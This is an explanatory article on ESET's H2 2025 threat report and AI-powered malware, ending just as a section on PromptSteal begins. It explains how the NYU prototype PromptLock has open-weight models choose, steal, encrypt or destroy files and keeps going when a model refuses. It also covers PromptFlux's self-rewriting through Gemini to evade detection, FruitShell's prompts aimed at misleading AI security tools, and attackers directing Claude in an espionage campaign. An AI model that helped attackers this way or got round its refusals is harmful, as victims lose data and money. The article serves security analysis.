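# ESET's H2 2025 Threat Report and the emergence of AI-powered malware

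## What did ESET publish, and what did it present in February 2026?

On 4 February 2026, the Slovak security software company ESET presented its *Threat Report H2 2025* to the African press. The presenters were Tony Anscombe, its chief security evangelist (in effect a spokesman), and Allan Juma, its lead cybersecurity engineer for East and Southern Africa. The report surveys cyberattacks worldwide. In it, ESET claimed that some malware, or software made to harm a computer's owner, for instance by stealing or locking data, had begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) while it ran. Kathy Gibson covered the presentation for the South African news site IT-Online, starting with the AI findings and going on to investment scams and ransomware.

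ESET (2025) announced the report from Bratislava on 16 December 2025, seven weeks before the February presentation. Its statistics cover June to November 2025, which is H2 in the company's own calendar. December counts toward the next half-year. In both the announcement and the report, ESET (2025) wrote that AI-powered malware "moved from theory to reality" during those six months.

### The company and its half-yearly reports

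ESET grew out of NOD, an antivirus program that Peter Paško and Miroslav Trnka created in 1987. They founded the company with Rudolf Hrubý in 1992, and it is still privately owned, according to its timeline. ESET (2026) reported revenue of €733 million for 2025, 6% more than the year before, and attributed the growth largely to business customers. The same announcement listed PromptLock, the program at the centre of the AI claim, first among the year's research discoveries. Because ESET sells protection, it profits when customers take a new danger seriously, so its account is worth comparing with outside evidence. The report already includes some of that evidence, since ESET took most of its other AI cases from Google and the AI developer Anthropic.

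ESET publishes a threat report every six months. It also publishes a separate series on "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for hacking groups that mostly work for or alongside governments. The statistics in the threat reports come from telemetry, the records that a security company's products send back from customers' devices. According to ESET's help pages, when one of its products detects a new threat, it may send the company a copy of the file, its name and location, the date and time, the process by which the threat arrived, and details of the operating system. Staff and automated systems in Bratislava then process the samples.

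Each detection in the resulting figures is one occasion on which a product recognised a threat, so the figures count attempted attacks rather than infected computers. They also describe ESET's customers, who are not spread evenly around the world. ESET warned that its ranking of countries by investment scam detections may be biased, because its products have long had good coverage in many of the countries with the most detections. Most of the report's charts show trends without absolute numbers because, ESET explained, people can easily misread such data, especially when comparing it with another company's telemetry.

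The document runs to 38 pages, about a third of them charts. Jiří Kropáč, who directs ESET's Threat Prevention Labs, signed the foreword, and ten of the company's specialists contributed. The main text has six chapters on trends, starting with three pages on AI. The second chapter covers Android malware that abuses near-field communication (NFC), the short-range radio link behind contactless payment, to relay a victim's card details to a thief. The next two cover Lumma Stealer, a data-stealing program sold to criminals that came back twice after police and security companies disrupted it in May 2025, and CloudEyE, a program that criminals rent to deliver other malware. The fifth covers Nomani, ESET's name for a family of scams that advertise fake investments on social media, often with AI-generated deepfake videos of well-known people. The last covers ransomware, malware that encrypts or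 steals files so that its operators can demand payment.

### The argument of the AI chapter

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text, including program code, in response to written instructions called prompts. People usually type prompts into a chatbot, but a program can also send them and act on the answers. Some models run only on their developers' servers, while others, called open-weight models, can be downloaded and run by anyone. The difference matters for malware because a company that hosts a model can block people who abuse it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how Google blocked the makers of an experimental program that sent prompts to its Gemini model. Nobody can block attackers in this way from using an open-weight model on a server they control.

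A proof of concept is a working demonstration that something can be done, not built for use on victims. Malware is "in the wild" when investigators find it in attacks on real victims, rather than in a laboratory or a database of samples. One such database is VirusTotal, an online service that scans uploaded files with many security products and lets paying users search the uploads. A suspicious file on VirusTotal may have come from a victim, a researcher, or its author testing which products detect it.

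In the chapter "Prediction made; prediction fulfilled", ESET wrote that it had predicted since the machine learning boom of the 2010s that the technology would produce new types of malware. Its own research and that of others suggested that this came true in 2025. The main evidence was PromptLock, ransomware that ESET's researchers found on VirusTotal and judged to be a proof of concept. They later learned that it was a prototype from New York University. ESET also cited a "handful" of other AI-powered threats, two of which had appeared in attacks on real victims. It added that attackers still mostly used AI for scams and for phishing, the fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money.

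ESET did publish the prediction, in a 2018 white paper on whether AI could power future malware. In the accompanying release, *Will Machine Learning reshape the threat landscape?*, its chief research officer Roman Kováč said there was no evidence of this yet but that "it could happen in the very near future". It happened seven years later. The forecast was broad and included criminals using machine learning to protect their own servers, pick out valuable victims, and learn which variants of a program are least likely to be caught. This last use is fairly close to what some of the 2025 programs attempt, though the forecast did not mention language models. In a blog post accompanying the paper, ESET (2018) complained of hype around AI, chiefly from security vendors who presented machine learning as a fail-safe defence.

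### AI inside the malware and AI in the attackers' hands

ESET used its labels loosely, with "AI-(co)generated malware" in the chapter's title, "AI-powered" in the text, and also "AI-driven" in the foreword. Together, these terms can refer to two different things.

In the narrow sense, AI-powered malware queries an AI model while it is running. Once on a computer, it sends a prompt to a model, receives commands or code in return, and executes them. In an AI-assisted attack, people use AI to prepare or run the attack, for instance to write part of the malware's code or the email that carries it. The malware itself can be ordinary, because code written by a chatbot doesn't need the chatbot to run.

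Google Threat Intelligence Group made much the same distinction in November 2025, six weeks before ESET's report. Its analysts had previously found attackers using AI for "productivity gains", such as research, translation-quality phishing texts and help with coding. Now they had also found programs that use what they called "just-in-time" AI to generate scripts or rewrite their own code during execution. They listed five programs with novel AI capabilities, but one of these, FruitShell, falls outside the narrow definition because it doesn't query a model. The prompts it contains are meant to mislead any AI-based security tool that examines the file. ESET left FruitShell out when it adopted Google's examples of malware that prompts a model during execution.

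The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, and that ESET recounted in its chapter, counts as an AI-assisted attack rather than AI-powered malware. The attackers had Anthropic's model Claude carry out several stages of the work, including testing for vulnerabilities and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and supervised. AI arguably did more in this operation than in any of the programs on ESET's list, but the definition depends on where the model is used, not on how much it does, and here the attackers used it themselves.

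It is easier to prove that malware is AI-powered than that attackers had AI assistance. An analyst who has a copy of AI-powered malware can point to the prompts inside it and the model it contacts. ESET inferred assistance from less direct evidence. In scam websites, it found checkbox emojis and other unusual symbols in the pages' code. In decoy documents aimed at organisations in Poland and Lithuania, it found turns of phrase that people rarely use. Those are reasonable hints, but a human author could have produced either. ESET acknowledged that attackers of every type use AI to some degree, and that it is difficult to tell which attacks should count as AI-powered.

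### What Anscombe told the press

According to Gibson's article, Anscombe said at the presentation that criminals had used AI for some time to polish their emails and help them build malware, but that ESET had only now seen "AI itself being used in or during an attack". *The ransomware evolution* (Tredger, 2026), published on the technology site ITWeb two days later, quotes him making the same point and connects it to PromptLock.

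He also cautioned the audience, saying "The AI hype is real" and "AI is not doing everything". With the first phrase he was complaining that there is a lot of hype and that it makes the situation harder to understand, not endorsing the hype.

The two messages are compatible, since one is about a new kind of malware and the other is about how much of the threat AI accounts for. The first needs a qualification, because Anscombe's example, PromptLock, was a university project, as he also explained. "During an attack" therefore describes what the program was designed to do, not an actual attack. Neither Gibson nor Tredger mentions PromptSteal, a better example from ESET's report. Google's analysts had found Russian state hackers using this document-stealing program against Ukraine in June 2025.

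In its December announcement and its two regional releases for the February briefings, ESET called PromptLock the first known AI-driven ransomware without mentioning that it was a proof of concept. Tredger's readers would not have learned this either. The fact appears in the report's AI chapter, where a journalist working from the summary could easily miss it.

ESET's regional releases are more cautious about how much AI-powered malware there is, though not consistently. For South Africa, ESET (2026) led with phishing, which made up 45.7% of the threats it detected there, compared with 32.5% in Africa as a whole, and said that established ways of deceiving people remained the main route of attack. It also described PromptLock as part of a "growing body" of AI-driven threats, though seven weeks earlier it had written of a handful, and it named no new case to explain the growth. ESET (2025)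 issued a similar release for Kenya, with a printed year that is evidently an error for 2026. The headline lists "AI co-generated malware" among the country's key cyber risks, but further down ESET wrote that AI-powered malware "remains rare".

The speakers had newer ransomware figures than the report. ESET had counted 6,937 victims named in 2025 on the websites where ransomware gangs publish stolen data, and it projected a 40% rise for the year. Tredger reports that in February Juma cited 7,826 victims, 50% more than in 2024, and warned that such sites name only victims who refused to pay. There was no count of AI-powered malware to update, but Juma forecast more of it, along with more deepfakes and AI-written emails. In its next half-yearly report, which covers December 2025 to May 2026, ESET (2026) added one discovery of its own, an Android program it named PromptSpy, and still described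 AI in malware as rare.

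## What is PromptLock, and where did it come from?

Researchers at New York University (NYU) made PromptLock in the summer of 2025 and called it Ransomware 3.0. ESET found the program before the researchers had published anything about it and named it PromptLock.

### From discovery to correction

In an interview published by ESET, Anton Cherepanov, a senior malware researcher there, said he checks each day's VirusTotal uploads for threats that are new or that security products have missed. In late August 2025 he noticed a program containing prompts for an OpenAI model. CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks* dates the discovery to 25 August, while Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025) dates it to the morning of 26 August. Cherepanov analysed the program with his colleague Peter Strýček, but they could learn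 nothing about its origin except that someone in the United States had uploaded it.

On 26 August, ESET (2025) announced PromptLock as the "first known AI-powered ransomware" and listed seven samples, four for Linux and three for Windows. Both this announcement and a press release the next day (ESET, 2025) described the program as a proof of concept, and Cherepanov told CyberScoop that ESET's telemetry showed no sign of attackers using it. The bitcoin address that the prompts supplied for ransom payments also suggested that the program was not built for real attacks. It appeared to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, and real extortionists would be unlikely to direct payments there. A function for destroying data also seemed unfinished.

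The explanation came on 28 August, when *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi et al., 2025), a preprint on arXiv, described a prototype that worked in the same way. The team consists of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers under Ramesh Karri, a professor at NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, and its funders include the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. According to NYU's student newspaper, Washington Square News (2025), the team began the research in late July and completed the evaluation by the end of August, so Cherepanov found the program only about a month after the project started.

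The NYU researchers contacted ESET. Two days after announcing its discovery, the company learned what it had found, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. On 3 September, ESET added a correction to the top of its post. It wrote that the NYU prototype "closely resembles" the samples and that this supported its view of PromptLock as a proof of concept. It still claimed to have found the first AI-powered ransomware. In its December threat report, ESET described the prototype and the samples as a match.

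*Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, an iTnews article that draws on NYU's somewhat different account, reports that ESET took the files for working ransomware made by criminals. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the paper's lead author, concluded that such systems are sophisticated enough to deceive security experts. ESET's August statements give this only limited support. The company didn't know who had written the program, and its remark that the destructive function was inactive "for now" suggests it suspected somebody was still developing it for real use. But before hearing from NYU, ESET had already correctly judged that the program was probably a proof of concept and that there was no evidence of attacks. Press coverage caused some of the alarm. CyberScoop's August article opened with ESET claiming to have found AI-powered ransomware "in the wild" and mentioned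 only further down that ESET had seen no attacks.

### A fixed program that requests its own code

Conventional ransomware contains harmful code written in advance. PromptLock has two parts, which ESET's threat report shows in a simplified diagram. The first is a main program, written in the programming language Go, that stays the same. It carries the prompts and sends them to a server running a language model. The second is a set of short scripts in another language, Lua, which the model writes in reply and the main program runs on the victim's computer. Lua scripts work on many kinds of system, so ESET also described the scripts as compatible with macOS, although its samples were only for Windows and Linux.

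Raz and colleagues divide the attack into four stages. First, scripts collect basic information about the computer and list its files. Second, the model identifies files that are likely to be sensitive, and another script tries to read them. Third, the model decides whether to copy the files to the attacker, encrypt them or destroy them, and writes a script to do so. Finally, it writes a ransom note, which can refer to the victim's own files.

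ESET and the researchers call the program autonomous, meaning that nobody has to direct it once it has started. But the researchers wrote the instructions for each stage, put the stages in order, and specified the three kinds of damage from which the model could choose. They also assumed that the program was already on the victim's computer. The project did not cover breaking in, spreading to other machines or negotiating the ransom, which take up much of a real gang's time.

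Language models sometimes write code that doesn't work, so PromptLock tries to correct faulty scripts without human help. The main program records what happened when a script ran and sends the log back to the model, which evaluates whether the script did its job. If it failed, the model receives its own comments on the fault and writes a corrected version, which the program then runs.

Cherepanov explained in the ESET interview that the prompts and the main program are identical on every run. The scripts vary because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. What the program does also depends on the files it finds. Raz and colleagues report that no two scripts in their experiments were identical, even when the prompt and the computer were the same, though some had similar outlines. This variation could make the program harder to detect, but Cherepanov noted that security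 products can still recognise the constant part.

In its first post, ESET wrote that PromptLock uses the OpenAI model "locally", which probably means that the model runs outside OpenAI's own servers, not necessarily on the victim's computer. The model named in ESET's samples, gpt-oss-20b, is open-weight, and people can run it on their own hardware with Ollama, a program that also lets other software send requests to the model. Putting it on the victim's computer would be cumbersome because the file is about 14 gigabytes. Cherepanov told CyberScoop that attackers wouldn't need to install the model anywhere in the victim's network, because the malware could reach a server elsewhere.

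In the NYU experiments, the model ran on a separate machine with two powerful graphics processors, and the prototype contacted it over a network. Raz and colleagues chose open-weight models partly because companies that host models may suspend the accounts of people who request ransomware. In the December report, ESET no longer described the model as local and instead referred to a server running it.

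### What the samples could do, and how they became public

ESET and the NYU researchers gave different accounts of whether PromptLock could destroy data. ESET wrote in its first post that this function appeared not to have been implemented, then called it embedded but inactive in a press release a day later. In their paper, however, Raz and colleagues list destruction among the functions they implemented, and it nearly always worked when they tested it on a small computer standing in for an industrial controller. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* suggested that leaving out destructive capabilities made sense in a controlled experiment, but the researchers had included them.

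ESET may have had an earlier version, since the team uploaded its work before testing was over. Another possible explanation is that the destructive script doesn't exist until the model writes it, so an analyst who examines the file can find only the instructions for it, which may look incomplete. ESET did not return to the question in its correction, but its December diagram includes destruction among the scripts' functions.

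The researchers' statements about the release are also hard to reconcile. Near the end of the paper, they write that "no usable ransomware samples were released". Yet Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reports that the team uploaded its proof of concept to VirusTotal during testing. An NYU spokesperson confirmed this to Tom's Hardware, as did Raz in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. Both statements can be true only if the samples on VirusTotal were not usable. NYU maintains that the program won't function outside the laboratory, perhaps because it relied on a model server that the team controlled. But ESET's discovery proves that outsiders could obtain the files, so the team had released samples in the ordinary sense of the word.

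Anscombe, ESET's spokesman, has described the upload in two ways. At the presentation in February 2026, according to Gibson, he said a group of university students had made the project public to see if anyone picked up on it. Computer Weekly's *ESET: Don’t fear the ‘AI Terminator’*, based on an interview with him, reports that the researchers published the source code "inadvertently". Both versions are paraphrases by journalists, who may have introduced some of the difference.

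Neither version fits well with what Raz told CyberScoop. By his account, the team uploaded the program deliberately, in its final round of testing, but the publicity was a surprise, which he called "a stroke of luck". According to iTnews, the researchers had not clearly marked the file as academic work. Computer Weekly's mention of source code also looks mistaken, because Raz and Cherepanov both refer to the finished program, which an analyst has to study to work out how it was made.

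Anscombe objects to such work becoming public, whatever the intention. "We don't recommend that you do this," he told the February audience, arguing that criminals could develop the program further and that the researchers would have done the criminals' work for them. He repeated the argument to Computer Weekly, saying that other people can take apart, modify and reuse anything in the public domain.

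The researchers reply, in effect, that defenders need to know about such attacks before criminals carry them out. Meet Udeshi, a co-author, told Washington Square News that the purpose was to alert the security community to a new class of threats. Raz told CyberScoop that the team had watched ransomware get worse while AI got a lot better. They thought combining the two would create a threat that nobody had yet found in real attacks, and they wanted to know whether it was feasible. Raz warned in NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* that real attackers were probably already developing similar tools.

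Anscombe's objection is stronger against the upload than against the research. Defenders can learn from a paper without the program being available to strangers, and the team evidently saw the danger, since Raz said it had withheld scripts, records of requests to the model and other material in case attackers used them. A clear label on the file would have prevented the confusion about its origin, but strangers could still have obtained the program. But Cherepanov had said that the program in its current form posed no serious threat, and Anscombe spoke of what criminals could do with it, without naming any who had. ESET had also published technical details of PromptLock and, like the researchers, said it did so to raise awareness.

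### Was it the first?

In its written statements, ESET calls PromptLock the first known AI-powered *ransomware*, but in February the claim became broader. Gibson reports that ESET had soon realised PromptLock was "possibly the first AI-powered malware", and Tredger quotes Anscombe as saying of AI's use during an attack, "that’s the first time we’ve seen that".

The broader claim is wrong. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified PromptFlux, an experimental program that queries Gemini, in early June 2025 and saw attackers using PromptSteal the same month. Cherepanov didn't find PromptLock until late August. Anscombe may have described ESET's own experience accurately if "we" meant only the company, but Google had published its dates in November, and ESET had summarised the same findings in its December report. The NYU researchers also cite an older prototype, BlackMamba, in which a language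 model wrote code for recording keystrokes while the program ran.

ESET has a better case for ransomware, though a Windows program called MalTerminal weakens it. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne found MalTerminal while searching VirusTotal for malware that contains prompts or access keys for AI services. It asks OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that the program contacts an OpenAI service that the company phased out in early November 2023, so somebody probably wrote it before then, nearly two years before PromptLock. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro call it "potentially the earliest known LLM-enabled malware". There is no evidence that anyone used it on victims, and it may have been a proof of concept or a tool for testing defences. PromptLock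 was also a proof of concept, so this doesn't strengthen ESET's case.

ESET's original announcement was defensible because it included the word "known", and in August SentinelOne's researchers had not yet made MalTerminal public. When ESET repeated the claim in December, it needed at least a qualification. ESET argued in the report that PromptLock differed from earlier finds because it used an OpenAI model to generate malicious scripts on the fly, but MalTerminal had also used an OpenAI model to generate malicious code while running.

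Raz and colleagues make the narrower claim that, to their knowledge, their work is the first to demonstrate and evaluate a ransomware attack that a language model directs from beginning to end, with tailored code and a personalised ransom note. MalTerminal does not obviously contradict this claim, because SentinelOne's researchers describe it as generating ransomware code, which is only one part of such an attack.

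## What did the university's experiments show?

Raz and colleagues posed three research questions about whether a language model could take the attacker's place in a ransomware attack. The first was whether a model could gather information about a computer and carry out each stage of the attack without human help. The second was how accurately it would pick out valuable files, choose what to do with them and adapt when something failed, and how far it could replace a skilled attacker. The third was about the attack's "behavioral footprint", the traces it leaves on the computer and the network, which matter mainly for detection.

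### Two models, three machines and ten planted files

The researchers ran the prototype with two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. They set up three kinds of target machine: a virtual Windows PC, a virtual Linux server like one a company might use, and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that stood in for an industrial controller. No real people used these machines, and the program could connect only to the model server.

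For each machine, the team put together ten sets of 200 to 500 files, each set including ten sensitive ones. They drew the sensitive files at random from a pool suited to the machine and scattered them among harmless documents, pictures and manuals. The sensitive files on the PC included tax returns and prescription histories. The server had staff records and access keys for cloud services, and the controller had firmware and settings for safety mechanisms.

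The researchers planted the sensitive files themselves, so they could count how many a model found. They describe 30 runs, ten for each machine. But they report a separate success rate for each model, in multiples of 10%, so each model apparently did all 30 runs.

### Finding the right files was the hard part

Both models wrote scripts that listed about 98% of the files. Working out which ones were sensitive was harder. The smaller model identified 63% of the planted files and the larger one 69%, and results were much worse on the controller. The table gives Raz and colleagues' main results for each machine.

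| | Personal computer | Company server | Industrial controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files identified, smaller model | 78% | 72% | 38% |
| Sensitive files identified, larger model | 83% | 78% | 48% |
| Runs in which the contents were extracted, smaller model | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Runs in which the contents were extracted, larger model | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Expected final step | Data theft | Encryption | Destruction |
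| Runs in which the final step worked, smaller model | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Runs in which the final step worked, larger model | 70% | 90% | 100% |

The researchers suggest that the models did better on the PC and the server because private information is easy to recognise. The controller's important files were often not private at all, and a model might have to read them to see why they matter. At this stage it had only the list of files. The planted files also had quite revealing names. One file on the PC had "Passwords" in its name, while a harmless picture was called "cat-829". People often name their files less helpfully, so the models would probably do worse on a real computer. The accuracy figures also count only the planted files that a model found, so flagging harmless files did not lower a model's score.

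The paper reports inconsistent figures for the identification step. Raz and colleagues write that a run passed this step only if the model found all ten sensitive files. They report that the larger model passed in every run on the controller, but also that it found fewer than half of the files there on average. Perhaps a run passed whenever the model produced a usable list. The averages in the table are the better measure of the model's performance on this step.

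Next, each model had to choose between stealing, encrypting and destroying the files. Both chose what the researchers had expected for each type of machine, except that the smaller model once chose to steal the server's files as well as encrypt them. This is limited evidence of tactical judgement, because the researchers had decided in advance which option was correct.

Across the two models, the final step worked in an average of 95% of runs for destruction and 85% for encryption. For data theft, the paper's text gives 65%, but the two figures in its table, 50% and 70%, average 60%. The table is the better source because it shows each model separately. Including the smaller model's one attempt at theft from the server, which succeeded, raises the rate only to 62%.

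When the models acted, the smaller model's scripts worked on 90% of the files it had selected, and the larger model's on 96%. If the failures were spread evenly, a typical run harmed about six of the ten planted files.

### How wrong encryption could count as a success

The prompts asked for a particular published encryption method. A run counted as a success if the script ran and altered the files. The researchers checked separately whether the script had followed the published method. The larger model's scripts always did. The smaller model's encryption scripts ran successfully on the server in eight runs, but only one was correct. The other seven had small errors, such as putting bytes in the wrong order.

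A victim might not notice the difference, because the files are unreadable either way, but it matters when somebody tries to recover them. Victims pay because they expect to get their files back, and a standard decryption tool would not restore files from those seven runs. Raz and colleagues point out that an attacker could adapt the tool to most of the simple errors. In rare cases, though, a mistake could weaken the encryption enough that a victim might not need to pay, or make the files impossible for anyone to recover. The researchers concluded that encryption needs a model like the larger one.

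The smaller model's 80% on the server therefore measures damage. The model encrypted files by the requested method in one run out of ten.

### The larger model often refused

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, was better at most of the work but much more likely to refuse it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and gpt-oss-120b often refused the program's requests to extract the contents of sensitive files. It completed that step in 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the machine, compared with 90% to 100% for the smaller model. It also refused some requests for the destruction script but still wrote a working one in all ten runs.

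A refusal did not necessarily stop the attack. In one server run that the researchers describe in detail, the larger model identified nine of the ten sensitive files but refused to help read them. The program moved on to the next stage, where the same model chose encryption and wrote a script that encrypted all nine. The ransom note was not personalised because the refusal had left the model without the files' contents.

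Raz and colleagues report that both models wrote a successful, personalised ransom note in every run. But the larger model failed to extract the files' contents in most of its runs, so its notes may often have been less personal than reported.

Refusals are also a weak defence when attackers have their own copy of a model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that malicious users can train these models further, and such training can make the models refuse less often or stop refusing.

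### What a run cost

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word. The prototype used about 23,000 tokens per complete run. Raz and colleagues estimated that a run would cost about $0.70 at GPT-5 prices. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model at the time, but they hadn't used it in the experiments.

The researchers' estimate of $0.70 per run looks too high. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* lists prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Even if all 23,000 tokens had been output, the run would have cost $0.23. The researchers may have allowed for GPT-5 producing more text than the models they tested, but they don't say so. A thousand runs would cost $700 by their estimate and at most $230 at OpenAI's listed prices, and either sum is trivial compared with a ransom.

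The researchers add that smaller open-weight models could bring the cost down to zero. These models could eliminate fees, but users would still have to pay for electricity and hardware, such as the powerful machine the researchers used to run their own models.

The researchers argue from these figures that automation could make small victims worth attacking, because gangs would need fewer skilled people. The cost of a run is poor evidence for this. Conventional ransomware also costs almost nothing to run on one more computer, since the code already exists. Gangs need skilled people largely for the parts of an attack that the project left out, and the $0.70 does not cover that work.

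### What the test supports about real attacks

The prototype did not try to break into a system, spread to other machines, gain administrator privileges, survive a restart or evade security products. It ran with an ordinary user's permissions and needed a working connection to the model. The researchers list most of these omissions as limitations and say that adding some of the missing abilities would make the prototype more like real ransomware, but they did not test this.

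The study is good evidence that, in August 2025, models anyone could download were able to write the code for the last part of a ransomware attack, correct some of their own mistakes and connect the steps without a person's help. It is much weaker evidence about how often such an attack would succeed against a real organisation. The title of NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* goes well beyond the experiments, in which the prototype attacked one undefended machine at a time.

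The study also does not show whether a model could replace a skilled attacker, because no human attacker tried the same tasks. The researchers did not run conventional ransomware on the same machines either. A program that encrypted every document would have hit all ten sensitive files, whereas the models missed about four. Selecting files can help a criminal in other ways, such as deciding what to steal, but a comparison would have shown what the model added and how much reliability was lost.

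The samples were small too. Each model's success rate on each machine comes from about ten runs, so the difference between 90% and 100% is a single run. A step that fails one time in ten would still have about a one-in-three chance of a perfect score.

Most of the models' work was ordinary programming, since legitimate software also lists, copies, encrypts and deletes files. OpenAI's own tests suggest that the two models were not especially good at hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss on hacking exercises to find out how dangerous someone could make it. Even then, it did worse than o3, another OpenAI model, which fell short of what the company classes as "High" cyber ability.

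Other research on the same generation of models also found that completing an attack was difficult. The research organisation RAND gave half the participants in an experiment AI tools, including o3, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, while the other half worked without them. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed any of three attacks from beginning to end.

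### How far models had moved by December 2026

These results come from 2025 models and are now badly out of date as a guide to what AI can do. The best later measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model has to move from machine to machine and take control. These tests cover much of what the NYU prototype left out.

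One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten and also completed a second range that no earlier model had. But these networks had deliberate weaknesses and nobody was defending them. The models also started with access to the network, much as PromptLock started on the victim's computer.

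AISI also estimates the longest hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a fairly similar estimate from the safety research firm Lyptus Research, a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Neither estimate is precise. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the two newest models completed nearly all of them, so the test could not measure their limits.

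AISI therefore built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker to find. It spent five months on the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

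Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, and cost $168. That is about 3,000 times as many tokens as a PromptLock run, a rough indication of how much more work it takes to take over a network than to encrypt files on one computer. At $168, a run is still cheap compared with human experts. During the test, the models also did original security research, developing new techniques and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

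Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, and a configuration error gave them more access to internal systems than intended, though no login details. The network ran automated security software, but some of Windows's built-in protection was off and nobody was watching for intruders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may still have been more secure than many real ones.

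Tests can also make models look weaker than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that evaluators may fail to bring out everything a model can do, and that outsiders have reportedly got better performance from some models than pre-release tests had shown. AISI called its December findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

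In the Zero Energy test, the models worked from an attacker's machine rather than from inside malware. The results therefore show what an attacker could get from a model, but not how well a program like PromptLock would perform with a newer one. The Astra models also run on OpenAI's servers, whereas PromptLock uses an open-weight model, so progress in open-weight models is more relevant to its design.

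Open-weight models have improved quickly too. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far on The Last Ones as a leading closed model from November 2025. Soon afterwards, Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, completed that range in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot later released the model for download.

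Refusals remain as patchy as they were in the NYU experiments. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's may appear in 2027.

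## Which other AI-powered malware did the report list, and was it used on real victims?

PromptLock was a university prototype, so ESET's claim that AI-powered malware had become a reality depends on the other three programs it listed, PromptFlux, PromptSteal and QuietVault. ESET took all three from the November 2025 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group. It wrote that PromptSteal and QuietVault had appeared in the wild and that PromptFlux was experimental. The original sources support this, but they also show that the AI model contributed fairly little to the two programs that attackers used.

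### PromptFlux, an unfinished experiment

PromptFlux is a dropper, a program that puts other software, usually malware, on a computer. While it shows a harmless-looking installer as a decoy, it requests a new version of its own code from Google's Gemini model and saves the result where Windows will run it at the next start. It apparently does this to evade static signatures, the file patterns that security products use to recognise known malware without running it, since a pattern taken from one copy may not match the next.

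Google Threat Intelligence Group found several versions. One periodically requests code for avoiding antivirus software, and another has Gemini rewrite the entire program every hour. Each new copy has to keep the decoy, the access key for Gemini and the instructions for the next rewrite, so an error in Gemini's output could stop the malware from rewriting itself again.

Probably none of this worked. In the version with periodic requests, the developer had disabled the function that would have replaced the program's code, although the program still logged Gemini's answers. Google's analysts concluded that PromptFlux was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's computer or network. It does try to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders, but only once it is already running on a machine. Google did not report that a rewritten copy had ever run successfully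 or escaped detection.

Google also did not link the program to a known group. The files had names suited to tricking users in any country or industry. The analysts associated this with criminals looking for money, but it is at most weak evidence of who was behind the program.

The opening summary of Google's report makes the evidence sound stronger than this. Google's analysts wrote that adversaries were deploying new AI-enabled malware "in active operations", and they named PromptFlux alongside PromptSteal in their first key finding. Of the two, only PromptSteal had been used in an operation. The analysts also described such malware as "still nascent". By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a transition to "industrial-scale" use of generative models, but that phrase refers to attackers' use of AI in general.

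### PromptSteal, used against Ukraine

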